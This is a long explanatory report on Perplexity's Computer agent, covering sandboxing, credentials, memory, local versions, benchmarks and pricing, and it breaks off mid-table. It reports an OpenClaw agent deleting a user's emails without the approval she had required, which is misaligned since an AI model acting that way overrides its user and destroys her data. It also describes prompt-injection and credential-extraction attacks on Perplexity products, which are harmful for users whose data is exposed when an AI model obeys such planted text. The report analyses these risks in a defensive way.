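The same snapshot can also start several machines, so a session can branch. For the trip to Japan, one branch could plan a route starting in Tokyo and another a route starting in Osaka. Both would begin with the flights and train times the agents had already found.

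At launch, Perplexity advertised work lasting months, so tasks that run longer than a week also need saved files and memory. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo anything outside the machine. If a sandbox fails just after the agent has emailed the slides, and SPACE restores a snapshot from half a minute earlier, the agent might send the email again unless other software has kept a record of it.

### Keys kept outside the machine

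To send that email, Computer needs a token, a piece of data that gives it access to the manager's Gmail account. In SPACE, such credentials stay outside the sandbox. The agent's program sends its request to a proxy, which checks whether the destination is allowed, adds the credential and forwards the request. A malicious program could read every file in the sandbox without finding the token. But this doesn't protect a password or token that the user pastes into the conversation, because it becomes part of the model's input.

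SiliconANGLE reports that users can supply their own encryption keys for the data stored in a sandbox. If a user revokes the key, new sandboxes cannot read the data. Revoking the key does not bring back a file that the agent has already sent to someone, so the article overstates the protection when it calls this "completely secure".

The main public security finding about Computer itself predates SPACE. In March 2026, the security researcher Yousif Astarabadi reported that he had extracted a credential for Claude from Computer's sandbox (PiunikaWeb, 2026). After six methods failed, another made the system write the credential to a file he could read. He then used it on his own laptop and saw no charges on his account. He concluded that he had Perplexity's master key and unlimited use of Claude at the company's expense.

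Perplexity's co-founder Denis Yarats replied that it was a temporary session token tied to Astarabadi's own account. Perplexity sends all Claude traffic through its own proxy and bills the user after a short delay. The session had produced 197 billing events, and the company revoked the token when it saw the post. Astarabadi, who had told Yarats and Srinivas about the problem before publishing, accepted the correction about billing.

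He also objected that the token worked outside the sandbox, and Yarats's reply did not settle this. If a malicious web page could trick Computer into revealing another customer's token, an attacker could use it from anywhere until it expired, and that customer would get the bill. Giving the token a short lifetime limits the damage from such a theft but does not prevent it.

SPACE should fix this if the token for the model now stays outside the sandbox with the others, but no public test appears to have confirmed that it does. *Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security firm Adversa AI, cites an outside analysis that found no visible credentials in the sandbox. This is weak reassurance because Astarabadi's first six attempts also found nothing.

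### The claim that the cloud is safer

At launch, Perplexity presented the cloud sandbox as a safer alternative to OpenClaw. Srinivas's comparison of OpenClaw with malware was about how easily an agent with access to a computer's files, passwords and settings can damage data or expose secrets. He told Goldman that Computer works in a locked-down environment away from the user's device. heise online's *Perplexity AI* called OpenClaw's security concept "catastrophic". Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reported that other companies saw the same opportunity.

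An incident days before the launch seemed to prove Srinivas right. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to TechBriefly (2026), this worked for weeks on an unimportant test inbox. When she connected her main inbox, the agent began deleting emails without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

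Accounts differ on how many emails were lost. TechBriefly reports more than 200, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports "hundreds". The researcher Kate Crawford said at a conference in March that the agent had deleted the entire inbox (Fortune, 2026). The first two figures are more likely to be correct because they come from coverage of Yue's own posts.

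The likely cause was the size of the main inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that, according to Yue, the inbox's size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens earlier text because the model's context is full. Her instruction to wait was probably lost in the process. Yue had also deleted the instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but she thought she might have missed some.

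A cloud sandbox would not have saved these emails, because the agent had permission to manage the account and could have deleted them from a virtual machine in a data centre. Running the task in Computer's cloud would at least have let Yue stop it from her phone. To prevent the deletions, she needed a rule enforced by software outside the model, such as the "Always ask" setting that Perplexity later added to connectors.

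### What isolation contains

Srinivas's argument holds for damage to the user's device. If an agent in the cloud deletes the wrong folder, installs a harmful program or fills the disk, it does so on a temporary machine. The manager's laptop contains files unrelated to the price comparison, and the agent cannot reach them. Perplexity's later local products give up some of this protection to gain access to those files.

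Each task runs in isolation, with its own kernel, files and browser, so a harmful download in one session should not affect other sessions or customers. Restrictions on outgoing traffic can also stop a compromised program from contacting servers its task does not need.

These are real advantages over an agent installed with full access to a personal computer, but they are smaller compared with a more careful local setup. The device's safety depends mostly on how much of it the agent can reach, and a local agent can have narrow access too. Claude Cowork, for example, also used a virtual machine and worked only in a folder the user had chosen.

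### Connected accounts and misleading web pages

Computer is useful largely because it can act outside its sandbox, but the sandbox doesn't protect against mistakes Computer makes there. Morales writes in *Computer for Enterprise*, a Perplexity help article, that there is "no risk" of code or browsing in a task changing or exposing anything outside the sandbox. That may be true of the virtual machine, but the same article describes Computer sending emails through a connected account. If Computer emails the manager's deck to the wrong mailing list, it could expose a confidential price even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

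Keeping the Gmail token outside the machine does not prevent this either, because the agent cannot copy the token but can still use it through the proxy. In one early test, Computer added and removed files directly in an online code repository instead of trying the changes in its sandbox first. According to Adversa AI, Computer has a confirmation step for sending messages, buying things and deleting data. How much this helps depends on whether users read the request before they click.

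Web pages are another way around the sandbox. A language model receives its instructions and the pages it reads as text in the same context. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone exploits this by putting text on a page or in a message that the model may follow as if it came from the user. A competitor's price page could, in principle, contain an instruction to send the manager's files to a stranger. The virtual machine would not detect the attack, because reading pages and sending files are normal parts of the job.

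Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests that Perplexity commissioned before the browser's release. Four techniques could extract private information from Gmail. Other researchers later found that a malicious calendar invitation could expose files on the user's computer. *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Perplexity has since patched that flaw.

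Neither finding proves that the same attack works on Computer, which runs its browser in the cloud. But Computer also reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send information out, a combination Adversa AI calls the "lethal trifecta". Perplexity uses a classifier called BrowseSafe to scan outside content for hidden instructions, but Adversa AI notes that the calendar attack got past it in Comet.

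Adversa AI's assessment gives Computer full marks for isolation. It gives none for checks on what leaves the system, because Adversa AI found no documented filter for passwords or personal data in outgoing content, though an undocumented one may exist. The contrast is plausible, but the scores are unreliable. The overall rating is 6.2 in one place and 4.00 in another, one item gets 4.5 out of 4, and some of the evidence concerns Comet or flaws from before Computer existed.

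### An attack on Perplexity's own servers

Moving work to the cloud also makes the provider a target. In late October and early November 2026, someone used an autonomous AI agent to look for credentials in Perplexity's infrastructure, apparently to get access to AI models on Amazon's cloud. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the largest burst was about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. The attacker used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses to avoid being blocked.

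Perplexity said that its controls had blocked every attempt to reach internal services, credentials or other users' data, and that Computer had detected the probing in the company's logs and alerted the security team. This is Perplexity's own account, but details such as the 3,681 failed searches for files in its cloud storage make it more credible. The attack was aimed at the company's servers in general, so it provides little evidence about whether code could escape from a SPACE sandbox.

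The attacker had more success elsewhere. At one of two other companies, the agent found a customer's access token in the project's history, though someone had deleted it from the code. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take control of the customer's workspace without needing any virtual machine to fail.

### What Perplexity keeps

A cloud agent also requires the user to put data on someone else's servers. If the manager uploads last year's sales figures for the comparison, Perplexity has a copy, and the parts the agents read go to whichever models do the work. OpenClaw often sends text to a model maker too, but the original files and the agent's records stay on the user's machine.

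Perplexity handles data differently depending on the account. The training rules below come from Perplexity. The 30-day figure for consumer files is less certain. It comes from Strac, which sells data-protection software.

| | Free, Pro and Max | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data for AI training | On by default | Never |
| Opting out | In the account's preferences, for future data only | Not needed |
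| Files attached to a conversation | Deleted after about 30 days | Deleted after seven days |

A Max subscriber therefore has the same default as someone with a free account. The setting is called "AI data retention", and turning it off does not remove data that Perplexity has already collected for training, so the cautious choice is to turn it off before giving Computer its first task. Perplexity's explanation of the consumer setting does not mention Computer's sandbox files or data from connected accounts. For Enterprise, Morales says explicitly that sandbox files, data from connected accounts, tasks and their results are not used for training.

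Agreements also forbid model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic from keeping enterprise customers' data or training on it. If a company moves to a consumer plan, the consumer default applies, and its staff have to opt out themselves.

The seven-day limit applies to attached files but not to the conversation, or thread, which Perplexity says stays until someone asks for its deletion. Files in an organisation's shared repository also stay until someone deletes them. After a user deletes an item from Computer's memory, Perplexity may keep it for up to 30 more days.

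Organisations with at least 50 seats, or one seat on the more expensive Enterprise Max plan, can set how long their threads are kept. According to Perplexity's *Data Retention for Enterprise*, this period begins when a thread is created, and later messages do not extend it. Morales writes that Computer follows the same settings. With a 30-day limit, a price comparison that the manager updates in the same thread every Monday could be deleted after the fifth Monday, and Perplexity cannot restore it.

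Connected services can have their own data retention rules. Perplexity states in Computer's entry in Slack's app directory that it stores data indefinitely and can delete it on request. It also promises to delete the data 30 days after a user disables or deletes their account.

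## Memory, connected accounts and work that lasts for weeks

The longer a job lasts, the more it depends on what the system remembers and which accounts it can still reach. Data Phoenix reported the launch claim that Computer could run tasks "for hours or even months". Computer supports some kinds of months-long jobs much better than others.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, separates jobs that end when the agent delivers a result from responsibilities that stay open as new events come in. A table of five competitors' prices is finished once the agent delivers it, but the agent has to keep checking those prices to keep a team informed about them.

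| What "months" could mean | Example | What users had by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One unbroken run | Agents read a large archive without stopping | No public example of a run lasting months |
| A task that pauses and resumes | The user answers a question four days later | Available |
| A job that repeats | A price comparison every Monday | Available, on a schedule or after an event |
| A standing role | An agent follows a market and reports changes | Teammates, a preview for Max subscribers |

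Repetition is technically the least impressive of these, but it is probably what most users will mean by a job that lasts for months. If a comparison run every Monday takes 20 minutes, it adds up to less than nine hours of work over six months. Before Computer, Perplexity had a simpler version called Tasks, which TestingCatalog says let Pro and Enterprise subscribers schedule a saved prompt for an ordinary search or a research run. It could not use the pages open in the user's Comet browser.

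Perplexity does not appear to have published figures on how long Computer's sessions last. By dawn after launch night, Karo had two small apps, four sets of research and an automation, but these were separate tasks rather than one long run. The sandbox figures from July show nine or ten reconnections for each new sandbox, so people seem to return to sessions often, but the figures don't show how many days later. A large usage study gives the average machine time per session, which doesn't show how long the longest jobs ran.

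### Fitting a long project into a limited context

Suppose the marketing manager keeps the weekly price comparison in one conversation, and each run adds 150,000 tokens of web pages and notes. Even a model that can take in a million tokens would run out of room in the seventh week.

The usual remedy is compaction. When the context is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise the older part and replaces that part with the summary. Several hundred thousand tokens might shrink to ten thousand. The summary will probably keep the competitors' names and the latest prices, but the model has to predict which smaller details will matter later. In the OpenClaw incident, compaction probably dropped Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval. After a second compaction, the agent works from a summary of a summary, and it can't recover a lost detail unless that detail is also stored somewhere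 else.

Files are a better place for anything that has to stay exact. Computer's agents write their findings to a shared workspace, so a long table of prices can sit in a file while the model reads only the rows it needs. For a job that lasts months, keeping a copy in a connected storage service is safer because the sandbox is temporary. The agent still has to know that the file exists, so the file's name must stay in the summary or the instructions.

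AAIF's *Karpathy’s LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (2026), a blog post from a Linux Foundation project, divides what an agent may need to remember into four kinds. The last column of the table below roughly matches them to parts of Computer.

| Kind of memory | What it stores | In the price comparison | Nearest part of Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Messages between user and agent | A request to add a sixth firm | The thread |
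| Semantic | Facts that outlast the conversation | Firm B sells only in Europe | Brain |
| Episodic | Past actions and their outcomes | Last week Firm D's site did not load | Brain and the thread |
| Procedural | How to do a job | The steps for checking a price | Saved skills |

### Brain

Brain is Computer's memory of preferences, corrections and lessons from earlier tasks. According to The Technology Express, Computer previously had no structured way to learn from past sessions. With Brain, if the manager says that prices should exclude tax, the next comparison should leave it out without a reminder.

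Perplexity first released Brain to Max and Enterprise Max subscribers as a research preview. The Technology Express places the preview in the same month as Personal Computer for the Mac, which suggests April or May. The company's release notes list Brain under 13 July, which may mark a wider release.

Subscribers could find Brain under "Customize" in the sidebar. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity releases Brain Memory System for Perplexity Computer* describes stored knowledge sorted by topic, with the context behind it and a 3D map for browsing. Most assistants' memory is hard to inspect, so this is an advantage if the finished product matches the description, which relied partly on signs from before the release. Perplexity stores threads separately, so a user who deletes an item from Brain probably has to delete the thread it came from too.

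A visible memory lets the user check for wrong lessons, which can do more damage than forgotten ones. If the manager once asked for prices in euros for a meeting in Paris, Brain might store that as a general preference and use euros in every later report. TestingCatalog expected Search, Computer and possibly Comet to share memory. The manager's private searches could then influence a work document.

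### Connecting an account

Memory gives the agent information from the past, and connectors give it access to the user's current email, files and messages. Most online services grant such access through a standard called OAuth, which works roughly as follows:

1. The user chooses a service in Computer, for example Gmail.
2. Google shows a page listing the access Perplexity wants, such as reading or sending email. The user signs in on Google's page and approves, so Perplexity does not receive the password.
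3. Google gives Perplexity a token that covers only the approved kinds of access.
4. When the agent needs the mailbox, Perplexity's software attaches the token to the request, and Google checks whether it covers that action.
5. The token expires after a short time, often an hour. Perplexity's software can renew it without asking again, as long as the user's approval still stands.

The approval covers kinds of action, whatever purpose the user had in mind. If the manager allows Computer to read email to find one supplier's quote, the same token may give it access to the whole mailbox. Some integrations have narrower access. According to Computer's listing on Microsoft Marketplace, the app can access personal information in the active message but cannot read or change other items in the mailbox.

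Approval can end without warning if the user withdraws it, an administrator blocks the app, or the user changes a password, which cancels existing Gmail tokens. Renewal then fails, and the service rejects the agent's requests until the user approves access again.

A job can also stall while the permission is still valid. Anthropic warns users of Claude Cowork that if they set a tool to "Always ask", a scheduled task may wait for their answer or finish without the tool. Computer has a setting with the same name, and any agent that runs while its user is away faces the same problem. The agent should wait for approval before it sends a message to customers, but the user may prefer to let it read a price file by approving access in advance.

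### Giving Computer work by chat and email

Users can start a task without opening Perplexity's website. At launch, Srinivas told Fortune (2026) that the company's staff used Computer to debug code, analyse metrics and produce marketing material, often from Slack or a phone. Computer also works in Microsoft Teams for people with a Pro, Enterprise Pro or Max account. Karo says Computer can also exchange tasks with Dots, OpenAI's personal agents.

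Since August, users have been able to email Computer, forward it a conversation or copy it in on one. According to *Perplexity annonce que «Computer», sa plateforme d'agents destinée aux tâches complexes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, Computer reads the entire conversation and any attachments it needs. It then replies in the same thread with the results, including files such as spreadsheets.

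This saves the manager from explaining a request that a colleague has already described in the thread. The manager can also easily share too much, because a long thread may contain a salary or a customer's complaint from weeks before. Older messages may come from people outside the company, and any message could contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Before copying Computer in, the manager should read the whole thread and check who else is on it.

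### Teammates

A Teammate has a role and can decide what needs doing, unlike a scheduled task, which does the same job each time. Kanchwala compares Teammates with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*. Each Teammate has its own thread, desktop and browser, and remembers the context of its work.

According to Sugue, the user can ask the Teammate in chat to connect a service such as Slack or GitHub, approve the permissions, and tell it which channels or projects to watch. For a larger goal, the Teammate divides the work and starts other agents, each on its own virtual computer, then collects and checks their results. After delivering the work, it can keep watching the project and make updates. Teammates in the same project share files and instructions, and can message each other when something changes.

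New Teammates and the agents they start use Claude Opus 5.5 unless the user chooses another model. This is an odd default for a company that argues for combining models from different makers.

Teammates inherit the permissions of the plugins the user has installed. This saves setup, but a Teammate that only needs to follow competitors may also get the mailbox access the user approved for another job. On a website without a connector, a Teammate can use its own browser with login details that Perplexity stores in encrypted form. A login usually gives access to the whole account, so it can let the agent do more than a connector would. The user can take over the browser if the agent gets stuck.

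Colleagues can only read a shared Teammate chat, but they can work with the Teammate in the Slack channels it monitors. The owner should assume that a colleague's request in those channels can draw on the owner's connected accounts, unless a test shows otherwise.

### A weekly report from first instruction to fourth delivery

In a hypothetical example, a marketing manager wants a report on five competitors every Monday, including their prices and any discounts that the sales staff have mentioned in Slack. The manager also wants a slide deck emailed to the team.

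The first instruction has to contain more than it would for a single report. Snowflake, a data company with its own agent, tells users to write each scheduled prompt as if the agent had never seen the request before, because the agent carries nothing over from earlier runs. Brain may make this less necessary in Computer, but relying on it would be risky. Xu and colleagues write that an ongoing task also needs conditions to maintain, an agreed period, and rules for ending or renewing it. The manager therefore specifies monthly prices without tax, a link for each price, a table that every run must update, and an end date in twelve weeks. If the agent cannot confirm a price that week, it must mark the price as unconfirmed.

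In week 1, the manager opens all five links and finds that Firm C's price includes tax. They correct the price in the conversation and add a note about Firm C to the saved instructions, so the correction does not depend on Brain. The agent saves the five web addresses in the table so it doesn't have to search for them again.

**Week 2.** Firm D has raised its price from $40 to $45. The agent compares the new figure with the table and puts the increase on the first slide. The manager checks the link for that price and skips the other four.

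In week 3, Firm A raises its price from $30 to $36 and moves its prices to a new page. The old page is still online at the saved address, so the agent finds the $30 price there and reports no change. Every step has succeeded, and the link is genuine. Recording the date of the visit would not help, because the agent did visit the page that morning. To catch the error, the agent would have to start from Firm A's home page each week and follow the current link to its prices.

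**Week 4.** On Friday, the company's IT department removes Computer from the sales channel in Slack, and the manager changes their Google password. On Monday, the agent can still read the public websites, but it can no longer read the discounts or send the email. A colleague soon asks where the report is, but the missing discounts are harder to notice, because the deck looks the same as one from a week when nobody offered any. The instruction should therefore require the agent to list every source it could not open.

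The manager reconnects Gmail and asks the agent to send the deck, then checks the Sent folder instead of relying on the agent's confirmation. Xu and colleagues describe a similar rule in AndroidWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate phones. A messaging task there counts as complete only when the message appears in the phone's records. The fourth report goes out that afternoon. It still lists Firm A's price as $30, and two weeks of matching entries in the table now make that price look reliable.

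There appears to be no public figure for how often Computer's recurring tasks fail. After nine months of nearly daily use, Karo rates it 7 out of 10 for automation and recurring work because it works but "runs need checking". A month of good reports would not show the manager that the task is reliable, since four runs are too few to reveal an occasional fault.

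## Versions that run on the user's own machine

At launch, Computer did all its work on Perplexity's servers, which is a problem when a job needs files that should not be uploaded. For example, if the marketing manager wants to compare the five competitors' prices with the company's planned prices and last year's sales, the cloud version requires the manager to upload the company's two files. Between April and October 2026, Perplexity released four versions that leave the files on the user's machine. They differ mainly in where the model runs, which affects how much of a file's content still goes to a server.

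| Arrangement and release date | Where the model runs | Where the files are | What leaves the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Computer for the Mac, 16 April | Mostly in the cloud | On the Mac | Whatever the cloud models need to read |
| Portable Computer, 25 August | On the user's Nvidia hardware | On the same machine | Only steps the user approves |
| Hybrid Compute, 1 September | In the cloud, with sensitive steps on the Mac | On the Mac | Everything except what the user keeps back |
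| Fully local mode, 20 October | On the Mac | On the Mac | Only steps the user approves |

### Local files with cloud models

Personal Computer relies mostly on remote models. According to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026), it could use more than 20 of them in April. The sales file stays on the Mac's disk, but its text goes to a server when a model has to read it. The user gains convenience, because the agent can open the Mac's files, see which applications are active and work in any of them.

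Hybrid Compute keeps some of that text on the Mac. MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* explains that tasks still start in the cloud, but a classifier on the Mac checks for sensitive information. If it finds any, the user can run that step on a local model or send the data to a cloud model anyway. According to Perplexity's explanation in Hall's *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*, the app also replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders before sending a task, and restores them when the answer comes back.

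Before the work begins, the user can check the list of files to be kept back. This matters because the classifier can miss sensitive items, and in a folder full of them even a low error rate can mean several misses. Perplexity has published the classifier, so outsiders can measure its error rate.

A local step's result can also reveal information. The cloud orchestrator coordinates both local and cloud steps, so it probably needs at least some of the local model's result. If that result shows only that the planned price is 12% above Firm B's, and Firm B advertises $40, the planned price must be $44.80.

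Jon Staff, who oversees Perplexity's Mac products, conceded in Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* that output made entirely by leading cloud models is almost always better than output from a mix of local and cloud models. He argued that some users need privacy or a lower price more than the best result.

### Local files with a local model

Portable Computer starts every task on the user's machine. It comes with a model, the software to run it, a harness, a sandbox and connectors, so the user does not have to assemble them. At launch, users could choose between Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, and PPLX 27B, a version that Perplexity had trained further for its own harness. Each has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Nuñez describes a demonstration in which the agent read a folder of tax and investment documents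 and pointed out unnecessary fees, while the counter for cloud credits stayed at zero.

A small model needs a simpler harness. Qwen 3.8 27B accepts about 260,000 tokens, but Perplexity found that the model performs worse beyond 100,000. The company therefore shortened the standing instructions, kept only a few core tools and made the harness load skills only when a task needs them. A long local job will still go through compaction much sooner than one on a model that accepts a million tokens.

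The fully local Mac mode works in a similar way, using Qwen 3.6 or a Perplexity version of it called PPLX Pro. *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline* (Hall, 2026) lists Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers among the applications this mode can use. While on a plane, the manager could combine the sales figures with a saved price table, but looking up the prices would still require a connection. Browsing the web and using online applications still rely on cloud models, with the user's permission, according to *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026).

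### How the local model gets advice

Sometimes the local model cannot finish a step. Portable Computer can then ask a larger cloud model for advice, a process known as adviser escalation. Suppose the manager's spreadsheet estimates the effect of a price cut, and two totals that should match do not. Based on gmagazine's account, the process would work like this:

1. The local model tries to reconcile the totals, fails, and requests help.
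2. The harness selects the relevant context, such as the formulas and column headings.
3. A classifier checks the selection for personal information.
4. The app shows the manager exactly what would leave the machine, and the manager approves or refuses.
5. If the manager approves, the selection goes to one of more than 15 cloud models.
6. The cloud model returns written advice, for example that one formula counts returned goods twice. It has no direct access to the files, the tools or the conversation.
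7. The local model applies the advice and continues.

The first step is the weakest, because a model that does not detect its own mistake will not request help. The second step has the same problem as a brief for a sub-agent, since the adviser cannot correct a figure that the harness left out. The classifier may also miss the planned prices, which are confidential but not personal, so the manager has to read the preview carefully.

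Anthropic offers developers a similar arrangement, with the handoff made within a single request. *The advisor strategy* reports that its small Haiku model scored 19.7% on BrowseComp alone and 41.2% with advice from the larger Opus. The gain supports the general idea, but Haiku with advice still scored 29% lower than the mid-sized Sonnet working alone.

### What the two main tests measure

Perplexity tested escalation on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The tasks cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*. Each task has an instruction, an isolated environment and a script that tests the result.

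| Setup | Tasks solved | Estimated model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 59.6% | About $0 |
| Local model with a cloud adviser | 73.0% | $0.415 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | $0.65 |

Advice closed 59% of the gap between the local model and Claude Opus 5, at 64% of the cost of using Opus throughout. Giving a random 64% of the tasks to Opus and the rest to the local model would also cost about $0.415 on average, with an expected score of 74.2%. The score with advice was 73.0%, a difference of about one of the 89 tasks, so on this test the adviser was no cheaper than splitting the work. The adviser's advantage is privacy, because it receives only selected material, while Opus working alone would have to read whatever the task required.

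The benchmark is also a poor guide to office work. A real user may refuse some requests for advice or take an hour to answer them. Cloud models have also improved since August. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64% on 1 October, though with a different harness. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with a newer version.

The other main test, Local Knowledge Work Bench, is closer to the manager's job. Perplexity built its 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. TechSpot's *Perplexity and Nvidia launch "Portable Computer"* gives these results:

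| Harness and model | Score |
|---|---|
| Portable Computer with PPLX 27B | 85.4% |
| Portable Computer with Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.6% |
| Pi, an open-source harness, with Qwen 3.8 27B | 77.6% |
| Hermes, another agent, with Qwen 3.8 27B | 74.0% |

The last three rows use the same model, so they can be used to compare the harnesses. The five-point lead over Pi amounts to fewer than three tasks, on a test that Perplexity designed itself. PPLX 27B scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen but used 678,000 tokens to Qwen's 520,000, so it probably takes longer on the same machine.

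A comparison on BrowseComp gives a rough idea of how much quality a user loses by leaving the cloud, which none of these four results measures. Portable Computer scored 66.7%, well ahead of Pi's 50.2%, but Perplexity had reported 83.8% for Deep Research in the cloud version. The local and cloud runs may have differed in more than the model.

### The hardware and its price

A local model has to fit in the machine's memory, along with the text it is working on. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. Quantisation reduces this by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. gmagazine reports that Portable Computer's Qwen model uses 3-bit quantisation. At 3 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 10 gigabytes, but the download is 17.4 gigabytes, so parts of it probably use more bits.

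Portable Computer's main platform is Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The setup costs $5,000, according to Gangwar's *Perplexity launches a local AI agent with zero token costs* (2026). A Linux PC with an Nvidia RTX graphics card also qualifies if the card has at least 24 gigabytes of memory, as the older GeForce RTX 3090 does. Nuñez and TechSpot report that such PCs could run it at launch, while SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026) describes RTX support as a later update for Windows machines.

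On the Mac, Hybrid Compute needs at least 24 gigabytes of memory and works best with 32. Perplexity recommends at least 36 for the fully local mode. As a rough guide to cost, the site that published Levytam's *Perplexity Computer Can Now Run Entirely on Your Mac* (2026) listed a discounted 16-inch MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Max chip at $3,499 in October. Buyers may want to check the memory before ordering, because Apple stopped selling several larger configurations of its desktop Macs in May during a global memory shortage.

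### When the machine pays for itself

"No token costs" is accurate for steps that the local model completes. It leaves out the machine, the electricity, the Perplexity subscription that all these versions require, any steps sent to the cloud, and the time someone spends fixing work that a stronger model would have got right.

Suppose a team buys a $5,000 machine only for this purpose, runs 5,000 tasks a year and pays $0.02 in electricity per task. Suppose also that the tasks resemble Terminal-Bench, so the costs and success rates above apply. Compared with using Claude Opus 5 throughout, the team saves 0.65 − a − 0.02 − d × L dollars per task, where a is the cost of the adviser, d is the additional share of tasks that fail, and L is the cost of a failure. Dividing $5,000 by the saving per task gives the number of tasks needed to break even.

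| Setup | Cost of a failure | Saving per task | Tasks to break even | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | $0 | $0.63 | 7,900 | 1.6 |
| Local model alone | $2 | $0.17 | 28,700 | 5.7 |
| With the adviser | $0 | $0.22 | 23,300 | 4.7 |
| With the adviser | $2 | $0.03 | 185,000 | 37 |

If a failure costs more than about $2.76, the machine never pays for itself with the local model alone. With the adviser, the limit is about $2.29, and few professionals can find and fix a mistake for either amount.

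Running tasks locally makes much more financial sense for simple, repetitive work. If the local model did the job as well as a cloud model that cost $2 per run, the team would break even after about 2,500 tasks, or six months. Someone who already owns a suitable Mac can start saving with the first task. Perplexity bills in credits, so a customer's savings may differ from these estimates.

### Perplexity's change of position on local access

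In February, Srinivas argued for running agents in the cloud and likened those with broad access to a personal machine to malware. Two weeks later, Perplexity announced an agent that would work with local files and applications. Its safeguards initially consisted of approval steps, activity logs and a stop switch, and Perplexity has since added a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

The company's reasons for the local versions are privacy, lower costs and access to the user's own files. Nvidia's Nader Khalil said at the August briefing that new open models had made local AI practical for everyday work. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by Stanford's Hazy Research group, had already made the stronger claim that local models could answer most of the queries people send to personal agents. Nvidia sells the hardware and Hazy Research develops local AI software, so both have an interest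 in this view, though Perplexity's test results partly support it.

These are good reasons to want a local agent, but they do not address the danger Srinivas described, because running the model on the user's computer does not reduce the agent's access to that computer. Only the safeguards can reduce it, and they prevent some kinds of damage better than others.

Portable Computer guards well against damaged files. Its sandbox limits which folders, programs and network connections the agent's code can use, and if the sandbox is unavailable, the harness does not run the tools. Nuñez contrasts this with open-source harnesses that by default run commands with all of the user's permissions. Personal Computer also creates its files in a sandbox, and MacRumors describes its actions as reversible.

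However, the fully local mode can work with Mail and Messages, and a sent message cannot be undone. An activity log would help the manager find out who received the planned prices, but it would not get them back. An approval step could prevent the mistake, but only if the manager read the request. Prompt injection also remains possible with a local model. Blocking unauthorised connections limits where stolen data can go, but it may not stop the agent from sending it through an email account the user has already approved.

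The April version of Personal Computer is riskier in one respect than the version first announced. The original needed a spare Mac mini, which could be limited to files the user chose to put there. As Gadget Hacks points out, the April version runs on the Mac the user already uses, which is likely to contain years of private documents and saved passwords.

The safeguards therefore only partly answer Srinivas's objection. They make Perplexity's local agents safer than an agent with unrestricted access, but no outside security audit of the four arrangements appears to be public. Until one is published, the manager could run the agent from a separate Mac user account that contains only the files for the price comparison.

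## Credits: what a task costs and why it is hard to predict

Work in the cloud version of Computer uses credits, and users learn the exact number only when the work is finished. In November, Karo rated the product 5 out of 10 for cost predictability, her lowest score in any category, even though Perplexity had by then added several ways to limit spending.

### Why a flat price is difficult

An ordinary search costs Perplexity roughly the same each time, because it involves one question, a few pages and a short answer. An agent's cost depends on how many times it calls a model, and nobody knows that number when the job starts. Model makers charge for each call by the token, with one price for the text that goes in and a higher one for the text that comes out. The model cost of a task is therefore the sum, over all its calls, of

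input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

The marketing manager's request for a comparison of five competitors might take the agent ten calls if each competitor lists its prices on one page. The same request might take fifty if two of them publish prices only in a PDF brochure and a third has a broken website.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had this problem in 2025. Its $20 subscription had allowed 500 requests a month, but the hardest requests had come to cost about ten times more. The company began limiting computing instead of requests, which confused many customers (Willison, 2025, *Cursor*).

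Charging the same price for every job can push up the average cost of a job. Suppose nine jobs in ten cost $0.50 to run and the tenth costs $10, for an average of $1.45. If a company charged that for every job, people with small jobs would pay almost three times what their work cost and might leave. People with large jobs would have reason to bring more of them, and the average would rise.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their agents by monthly subscription, but with usage limits. Most paid Claude plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. A user who reaches a limit can wait or pay for more. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* describes a similar arrangement. Subscribers can predict their bill but not how much work it will cover. Heavy users can get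 computing worth far more than the subscription price. Caswell (2026), in *'The math doesn't work'*, reports an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that values the computing available on a $200 plan at thousands of dollars.

### Plans and credits since launch

| Plan | At launch | Around 1 June | By December |
|---|---|---|---|
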